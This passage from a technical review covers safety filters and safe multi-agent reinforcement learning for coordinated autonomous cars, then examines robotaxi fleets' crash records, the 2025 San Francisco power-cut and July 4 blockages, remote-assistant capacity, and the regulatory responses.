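The proof assumes that the cars move exactly as the model predicts. It also assumes that they start in a state from which they can still avoid a collision, and that this remains true whenever another car joins. Finally, it assumes that all the cars cooperate and exchange their data reliably and without delay.

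### Tests on two maps

Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on maps of two sites in Aachen, a roundabout with 16 cars and an unsignalled junction with 12. To make the task hard, they used ten partly trained policies that collide often. The table gives results from 60 one-minute runs per filter. A run loses the guarantee if at any moment the predicted emergency stop would break a margin.

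| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Emergency braking per 1,000 decisions | Cars reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One step ahead, same margins | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Emergency stop over a fixed period | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Accept the proposal or brake fully | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Xu and colleagues' filter | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

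The filter in the second row uses the same exact outlines as the last, so its collisions come from looking only one step ahead. In the tests of one-step filters, every collision followed a step where the filter permitted no action. The fourth filter makes the same kind of check as the last, but replaces every rejected proposal with full braking, so it brakes about 20 times as often. In these tests, more cars reached their exits with a good filter, because a car that collided had to start again on a new route.

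The researchers then compared filtered policies with human drivers. They took recordings of 1,264 cars and vans that drove a total of 115 km at the same roundabout, and replaced every vehicle with a simulated one that had the same route and starting time. None of the simulated vehicles collided, and all reached their goals. Their median trip took 10.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 for the human drivers.

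About 90% of the time saved came before the cars joined the ring. Human drivers entered half the time when the next circulating car was 3.9 seconds away, while the simulated cars did so at 1.4 seconds. They could accept smaller gaps partly because they knew the other cars' routes. But the filter has no rule about right of way, so a car could enter and make a circulating car brake. The 14% saving therefore comes partly from ignoring right of way, which the human drivers obeyed. The simulated cars also gave a rougher ride, with typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) about four times as high.

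By the rule of three, 115 km without a collision shows only that collisions happen less than about once every 38 km. The proof is much stronger evidence, but it applies to the simulated cars.

A filter can also make exploration safe during training, which most learning algorithms do not. Xu and colleagues continued to train the ten unsafe policies on both maps with the filter switched on and a small penalty for each correction. No car collided in any of the 20 training runs. When they trained the same policies without a filter, using an ordinary penalty for near approaches, the cars collided 2.29 times per km. The filtered training also reduced the policies' collision rate with the filter switched off, from 0.89 per km to 0.04.

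### One joint filter or one in each car

The results above come from separate filters, where each car computes only its own controls. Xu and colleagues also tested a joint filter with the same margins and emergency stop, which computes every car's controls in one optimisation.

The cars need new controls every 100 milliseconds, and the joint filter took longer than that with 20 or more cars. The separate filters took an average of 3.3 milliseconds with two cars and 8.0 with 50. Each car has to consider only the cars it could reach before both have stopped. In dense traffic everyone drives more slowly, so the number of cars within that range stops growing.

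Separate filters also need less communication than a joint filter. Each car broadcasts its state and route once per step and does not need the others' decisions. A joint filter must collect the data in one place and send every car its controls in time.

Separate filters can fail because two cars share one margin. If each car only had to stay clear of the place where the other is predicted to stop, both could move to the same third place and collide. A filter that split the margin in roughly this way lost its safety guarantee in 4 of 60 runs, though no collision followed.

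For each step of the stop, Xu and colleagues instead fix a direction between the two cars' predicted positions and limit how far each car may move towards the other along it. If the backup value is 4 m and α is 0.5, the margin may shrink to 2 m, leaving the cars 2 m to divide between them. The limits add up to the permitted total, as in the responsibility allocations described earlier, and the car approaching the other gets the larger share.

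Fixed shares make the filters somewhat more conservative. With equal shares of 1 m, a car that wants to use 1.5 m has to stay within 1 m even if the other needs only 0.2 m, whereas a joint filter would allow both. In the tests, the cars' mean speed with separate filters was within 1% of their speed with the joint filter for up to 20 cars, and at most 5% lower for more. The joint filter used emergency braking more often, 7.4 times per 1,000 decisions compared with 3.3, because it made both cars brake when a check failed. For a fleet at a busy junction, separate filters seem clearly better if the cars can rely on the broadcasts.

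### Barrier values as training rewards

The barrier condition can also help during training, without a filter on the road. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) penalises cars in training according to how far their proposed actions would violate the condition. The penalty is zero if the condition holds. Otherwise it grows in proportion to the violation, up to a maximum of 1 at a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a violation of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.25. Each car's penalty combines its violations towards other cars and towards the two edges of the road, and a separate reward encourages it to move forward.

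This penalty depends on what the cars are about to do, unlike one based on distance alone. It is zero for two cars that are close but moving apart.

They tested the reward at a simulated four-way junction with several lanes. The simulated cars had the dimensions of small model cars and a top speed of 1 m/s. One baseline penalised short distances, and the other penalised a short time to collision. The test score was the number of cars that reached their exits in one minute, minus the number of collisions and a small penalty for rough driving.

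| Training reward | Average score over all settings | Spread between settings | Best score | Correction a filter would still make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |

The barrier reward's main advantage was that it was easier to tune. It worked well at every setting tested, while the baselines often failed, although the baselines' averages depend on which settings the researchers included. A well-tuned time-to-collision penalty came within about 10% of the best score. The score also doesn't show the collision rate, since ten exits with one collision score the same as nine exits with none.

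Later tests by Xu and colleagues gave less favourable results for this one-step version. They trained policies with three different rewards and counted collisions without a filter. On the map used for training, the time-to-collision reward led to 0.86 collisions per km, the one-step barrier reward to 0.71, and a reward based on the complete emergency stop to 0.05. On the other map, the rates were 1.27, 1.61 and 0.59, in the same order. A better reward can therefore make a policy much safer on familiar roads, but the policy still needs a filter on new ones.

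### Learning where safety is possible

A full-braking check is a simple way to show that a state is safe, but it can miss better escapes, such as steering into an empty lane. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) let the agents learn the escape manoeuvre. Their constraint is state-wise, meaning it must hold in every state the agents visit.

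The method starts from the controlled invariant set, the states from which the agents can stay safe forever. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 10 m from a wall that it can't steer around, is outside this set because it needs 18.75 m to stop, even though it has not yet broken any limit. At 20 m it would be inside. Rewarding a car for progress makes no sense when it is outside the set, so the method gives it a different objective there.

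Each agent learns two policies. The safety policy only tries to keep the margins as large as possible, and the task policy earns the reward. For a given joint safety policy, the safety value of a state *x* followed by *x*′ is:

$$V_h(x)=\gamma_h\,\min\{h(x),\,V_h(x')\}$$

This value is the smallest discounted margin along the future path. If the margins are 3, 1 and −1 m over the next three steps and stay positive afterwards, and γ is 0.9, the value is about −0.73. The negative sign shows that the path becomes unsafe, because the discount shrinks later margins but never changes their sign.

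Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agents improve their safety policies one at a time, while the others keep theirs fixed.
2. The program finds all the states with a safety value of zero or above, which form the region known to be safe.
3. Inside that region, each agent in turn chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those that keep the whole team inside, given what the others will do.
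4. Outside the region, every agent follows its safety policy.

Taking turns greatly reduces computation. Ten cars with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, but the program compares only 50 options per round in each state. Li and Azizan prove that the known region never shrinks and that every agent always has a permitted action, because the action it chose before remains available.

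They also prove that the method settles at a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team's result alone without breaking the shared constraint. As with the pick-up bay in an earlier section, this equilibrium may be worse than the best joint policy. The region can also be too small. Suppose two cars stand nose to tail and a lorry is rolling towards them from behind. They can escape only if both move forward. If both safety policies tell them to stay, neither car gains by changing alone, because the rear car would hit the front one if only it moved, and the lorry would still hit the rear car if only the front one moved. The method would therefore treat the situation as hopeless.

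The proofs apply to a finite number of states and exact calculations. For continuous movement, Li and Azizan replace the exact calculations with neural networks and a Lagrange multiplier, and state that this version doesn't generally keep the strict guarantees. They tested it on simulated walking robots in which two to four agents each controlled some of the joints. It earned much higher rewards than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with as few violations or fewer by the end of training. Early in training on one robot, it broke the limits more often than MACPO because it learned to run fast before learning to obey the speed limit.

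### Predictive control with a learned model

An earlier method, *DeepSafeMPC* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2024), combines learning with the kind of predictive control described in the section on planning, but without a known model of the vehicle. Instead, it trains a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. MAPPO proposes the actions, and a central optimiser adjusts them to lower the total cost predicted over the next few steps.

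In simulated robots with two agents each, the optimiser cut the cost from over 900 to about 600. It isn't clear how unsafe a cost of 600 is, because the paper defines the cost in one place as the robot's speed and in another as 1 for every step above a speed limit. By the second definition, the robot was still breaking the limit often, although under the first the cost could reach zero only if the robot stood still.

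Wang, Pu and colleagues report that the error in predicting the next state fell below 0.0015 and give a proof that it stays bounded. The actions can still be unsafe, because the optimiser feeds each prediction into the next, so small errors can add up over the planning period, and it leaves no margin for them. The researchers leave modelling this uncertainty and applying the constraints during training to future work. Compared with the filter of Xu and colleagues, the method needs no equations of motion, but it can't guarantee that a safe action will still exist at the next step.

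### What the guarantee depends on

A proof that a filter prevents collisions applies to a model of the cars. Its value on the road depends on how far real cars can deviate from that model before they use up the clearance. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the clearance was 10 cm between cars and 2 cm at the lane edges. The table shows how some ordinary errors would affect a car travelling at 15 m/s.

| Assumption | Example of an error | Effect |
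|---|---|---|
| The brakes work as modelled | Braking at 5 m/s² instead of 6 | The car stops 3.75 m too late |
| Positions are exact | A satellite position that is off by 2 m | The predicted gap is wrong by up to 2 m |
| Every message arrives | One broadcast is lost while the sender accelerates instead of braking | The sender would stop about 2.3 m further on than expected |

All three effects are at least 20 times the 10 cm clearance between cars. Brakes half a per cent weaker than the model assumes would use up that clearance. Lost messages are also common, as the road tests of connected cars described earlier showed.

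An engineer can allow for errors of a known size by predicting the worst case. If the car in front might brake at 6 m/s² and the one behind at only 5, a gap of 3.85 m at 15 m/s restores the guarantee for that error. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes a similar allowance, with much more cautious braking values. But each allowance uses road space, and the short trips in the roundabout test depended partly on small gaps. On ice, or with a badly worn tyre, the real error could also exceed the allowance.

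The guarantee covers only the moments when the filter runs, ten times a second. Two cars driving toward each other, each at 15 m/s, get 3 m closer between checks, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a brief scrape in that time. It also doesn't rule out deadlock.

Road users outside the team are the hardest case, because the predicted emergency stop assumes that everyone brakes at once. A human driver following closely may react a second too late. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car at that speed and the car has no room to steer round her, there is no safe action for any filter to find. The car would have had to slow down before she appeared, which requires judging where people might be hidden. Xu and colleagues excluded pedestrians and cyclists from their comparison and replaced every human driver with a controlled car. They leave mixed traffic and tests on physical vehicles to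 future work.

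## What have robotaxi fleets on public roads shown?

Robotaxis on public roads don't seem to use the joint planning described in earlier sections. According to the companies' own documents, each car plans its own movements, while the fleet shares software, dispatching and a pool of human helpers. The fleets have a good record on crashes but a worse one on blocked roads, largely because of what the cars share.

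### How far the cars coordinate

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked operators of driverless vehicles how their staff help the vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff only give advice and the truck stays in control. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox gave much the same answer. Tesla's staff can, as a last resort, drive a stuck robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph.

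When a Waymo car is unsure, for instance about how to get around an obstacle, it sends a request to a pool of assistants, none of whom watches a particular car. An available assistant certified for that kind of question answers, usually within seconds, and the car can reject the advice. According to Waymo's letter, the cars resolve most of their questions themselves before an assistant replies.

The companies do control some things for the whole fleet. Waymo can call its cars back to their depots, tell them to pull over, or mark a region where the power is out so that every car there has the same information. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis. This resembles the shared chargers and staff described in an earlier section, where cars affect one another only through a common limit.

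None of these letters describes cars that plan their movements together or run a joint safety filter. Markey asked only about remote assistance, so a company could have left out other forms of coordination. But there is no good reason to treat these fleets' record as a test of the joint planning methods.

### The crash record

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that, per mile, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

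Until the federal rules changed in 2025, robotaxi companies had to report far more minor incidents than human drivers did, so the researchers first had to make the two datasets comparable. They removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or there was no real crash. They read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. For example, a crash that set off an airbag counted, but one where somebody complained of pain and then left did not. Of 736 crashes across all companies, 22% met this standard, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

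Those cars drove about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes instead of about 64. If crashes are independent, chance could account for a Waymo count between about 49 and 82, which puts the reduction between 60% and 76%.

Deciding which crashes to count adds further uncertainty. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 driverless crashes, more than twice as many as they counted. IIHS notes that around half of all crashes go unreported, so the human figure probably omits some crashes that would have been counted for Waymo, which would make Waymo look worse by comparison.

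Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so the study has no rates for them.

Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to November 19. Without mileage, this count doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous than others, because they may drive most of the miles.

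### What a crash rate leaves out

Crash rates don't include a robotaxi that stops in the middle of a junction without a collision, just as they wouldn't include the four cars in an earlier section that all gave way to each other. If the stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance, any resulting harm to the patient is also missing from the crash rate.

Miles driven are also a poor measure of the evidence about fleet-wide failures. A power cut that affects hundreds of cars is only one test of the fleet, however many miles those cars have driven, whereas 64 crashes on separate occasions are 64 tests of how individual cars behave. An operator would need 29 major emergencies in a row without a serious blockage to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten leads to a blockage of that kind. San Francisco had two serious blockages in less than seven months.

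### The power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

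According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions until they got a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so the rule worked most of the time.

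Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without help. That is about two stops per car and at least 53 hours in total. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the filing counts stops. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and that first responders moved a car in two cases.

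According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. One emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes on the company's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called that line 31 times. The surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline, so the city had trouble reaching the company when it needed cars moved.

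Hundreds of cars with the same rule met the same conditions on the same evening, so their requests for confirmation were strongly correlated, and they all had to wait for the same team. Thousands of human drivers decided for themselves what to do at the dark junctions, though some no doubt decided badly. Asking for confirmation still seems sensible for a single car at a broken traffic light, because it takes a few seconds and may prevent a crash.

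Philip Koopman, a critic of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety discussed earlier, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025), rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, although the cars' software included the rule that produced the requests.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, but the ratio is only a rough guide to the workload because some cars are off the road at any given time and some assistants are not certified to answer every question. By August the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*), which would mean about 57 cars per assistant if staffing had stayed the same. Waymo told Markey that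 its ratio of operators to vehicles was confidential, although the same letter gives both numbers.

Whether 70 assistants are enough depends on how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. If all 3,000 cars are on the road, each asks about once every 30 minutes, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds, about 50 assistants are busy on average. If the cars ask independently, more than 70 are needed at once about 0.3% of the time.

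Now suppose 800 of the cars are in a city without power, and each drives for only five minutes between one answer and its next request. The assistants can answer 140 requests per minute, but the cars would send more than 200 if they got immediate answers. The queue grows until enough cars are waiting, and therefore not sending new requests, to bring the two rates into balance:

$$\frac{n_1}{u_1+T}+\frac{n_2}{u_2+T}=\frac{c}{s}$$

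*n*₁ is the number of cars in the city and *n*₂ the number elsewhere, *u* is how long each car drives between requests, and *T* is the time from a request to its answer. Each of the *c* assistants takes time *s* per answer. The table gives the results if everyone shares one queue.

| Situation | Time until a car gets an answer | Cars waiting in the city at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 0.5 min | 13 |
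| Power cut | 5.3 min | 410 |
| Power cut, 45 seconds per answer | 14 min | 590 |
| Power cut, twice as many assistants | 0.5 min | 70 |
| Power cut, cars in the city ask every 20 minutes | 0.5 min | 20 |

Only the number of assistants, the size of the fleet and the rough number of cars in the city come from Waymo, so this example doesn't reconstruct the actual evening. It probably overstates the delays, because real cars resolve many of their own questions while they wait. But it shows that when the queue is full, the wait more than doubles if each answer takes 50% longer. A car in Phoenix would also wait 5.3 minutes unless the company gave it priority.

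The last row resembles one of Waymo's remedies: the company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Taking cars off the road early, as Zoox's approach allows, would also help. In the example, parking a little over half of the 800 cars would bring requests back within the assistants' capacity.

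The order in which staff answer robotaxis matters too. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. Smith suggests that such jams may be hard to clear if a company treats each car as independent. If ten robotaxis stand in one lane, advice to the second is useless until the first has moved. A first-come, first-served queue could send nine out of ten answers to cars that can't use them. Giving priority to the front car in each lane, as at Dresner and Stone's simulated junction, would help.

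### July 4, 2026

Traffic triggered the second blockage, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the July 4 fireworks. Many of the Waymo cars that got stuck were in the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens were stranded. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports more than 30 in the event's only parking area.

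Some of the cars ran out of charge. Waymo said their batteries drained while they idled in extreme congestion (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). If a stationary car uses 3 kW for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, three hours in a jam would use 9 kWh, or a tenth of a 90 kWh battery. That is enough to strand a car that was about to recharge.

The charging plans described earlier work best when cars run low at different times. Here one jam drained many batteries at once and cut the cars off from their chargers. A dispatcher could allow for this by sending only well-charged cars to a large event, or by limiting how many cars go.

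Waymo was not the only cause of the July 4th traffic in San Francisco. SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) describes a line of stalled Waymos that blocked a key connecting road, and quotes the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who said the stalled cars were only part of the problem. Uber reported that 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less by 9 pm, and blamed Waymo for obstructing key roads. Uber competes with Waymo, and its figure doesn't establish who caused the congestion.

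The head of the local firefighters' union told KQED that Waymos sometimes travel in a long line, and that "if the first one doesn't know what to do, the rest turn into paperweights". String stability, described earlier, would not prevent this because it concerns how hard the followers brake. The cars behind need a way round the first car or someone who can move it.

### Drivers who are not on the team

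Human drivers make up most of the traffic around a robotaxi, and its operator cannot direct them. Suppose 5% of the cars in a city belong to one fleet and cars meet at random. One meeting in 400 is between two fleet cars, and 38 in 400 are between a fleet car and a car outside the fleet, so even perfect coordination within the fleet would affect very few meetings. If the fleet had 50% of the cars, a quarter of all meetings would be between two fleet cars. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, reservations brought little overall improvement when half the drivers were human.

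But fleet cars cluster at depots, airports and large events, and on July 4 they were lined up behind one another. Coordination would probably help most in such places, even if the fleet is a small part of the city's traffic.

The crash data give some idea of how much one careful car can achieve among human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS results, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A robotaxi can control the gap in front of it much better than the gap behind it, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety likewise makes the following car responsible for keeping a safe distance.

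Caution costs more time as human traffic gets denser. Suppose a car wants to cross a stream of traffic that won't make room for it. If other cars pass at random at an average rate *q*, and the car needs a gap of τ seconds, its average wait is:

$$W=\frac{e^{q\tau}-q\tau-1}{q}$$

If one car passes every three seconds on average, a driver who accepts a four-second gap waits about 4 seconds, while a robotaxi that needs a seven-second gap waits about 21. If a car passes every two seconds, the waits rise to 9 and 57 seconds. Ten such robotaxis in a line would then take more than nine minutes to cross if each needed its own gap. A rule that adds little delay on an ordinary evening can therefore block a road during a major event, even if every car's software and battery are working normally.

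If the passing cars belonged to the same fleet, one of them could slow down to make a gap. Human drivers sometimes do this too, but a planner can't rely on it. We can learn little about such situations from earlier simulations, because Teng and colleagues treat human drivers only as part of the environment and Xu and colleagues leave them out. A model of human driving can also go out of date, since people may learn that robotaxis usually give way and start to exploit this.

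### How regulators responded

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances and firefighters or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and planned to meet developers that month to look for solutions. The letter went to the whole industry, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as its obvious target.

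California went further with Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. Most of it takes effect in July 2028. It builds on rules that have applied since July 1, 2026 (Legal 500, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, 2026). The table separates problems with a single car's decisions from problems with the fleet.

| Measure | In force | Main concern |
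|---|---|---|
| Answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds | July 2026 | Fleet: many calls may come at once |
| Direct cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of a message | July 2026 | Fleet: one order to many cars |
| Keep enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous assistance sessions | July 2028 | Fleet: correlated requests |
| Tell local governments where cars are, and their condition, during a fleetwide failure | July 2028 | Fleet |
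| Send a local technician to a car that is stuck or obstructing traffic | July 2028 | Single car, but many may need one together |
| Pay up to $10,000 per car that blocks first responders for over 30 minutes in an emergency | July 2028 | Single car |

The capacity rule comes closest to addressing the failure of December 2025, but its effect will depend on what "maximum" means. If it means the most sessions the staff can handle, a company with 70 assistants needs only 70 good connections, and 400 cars requesting help at once would still face delays. A rule based on the number of cars that might request help at once would be much stricter, but it might also be very expensive to meet unless the company could reduce requests or take cars off the road quickly.

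If 30 robotaxis are told to leave an area and all head for the same exit, they may block the road the ambulance needs. A planner could prevent this by choosing their routes and the order in which they leave, and it would only have to control the company's own cars. This seems a more realistic first use of joint planning than coordinating a junction where every car has to take part.

The penalties may be too small to change how a large company prepares. The maximum for the three cars that SFCTA describes as hindering emergency services during the power cut would have been $30,000. The quarterly records that companies must send to the state may matter more. They will cover immobilised cars, obstructions and the response to fleetwide failures, and the state must publish summaries for each company. Researchers would then have regular data on blocked roads, which crash reports don't provide. At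 the city's March 2026 hearing on the power cut, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Land Line reports that Waymo had suspended freeway driving earlier in the year and still operates on surface streets.

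Unlike the two blockages in San Francisco, this is mainly a problem of an individual car's judgement. A lone robotaxi on an empty freeway could make the same mistake, and better dispatching would not help it recognise a closed lane. But all of Waymo's cars may share the weakness, which is a reason to restrict the whole fleet, not just the cars that entered the zones. Waymo could still reduce the risk by sharing information, marking a construction zone for every other car once one car or a road crew has reported it, as it now does with power cuts.
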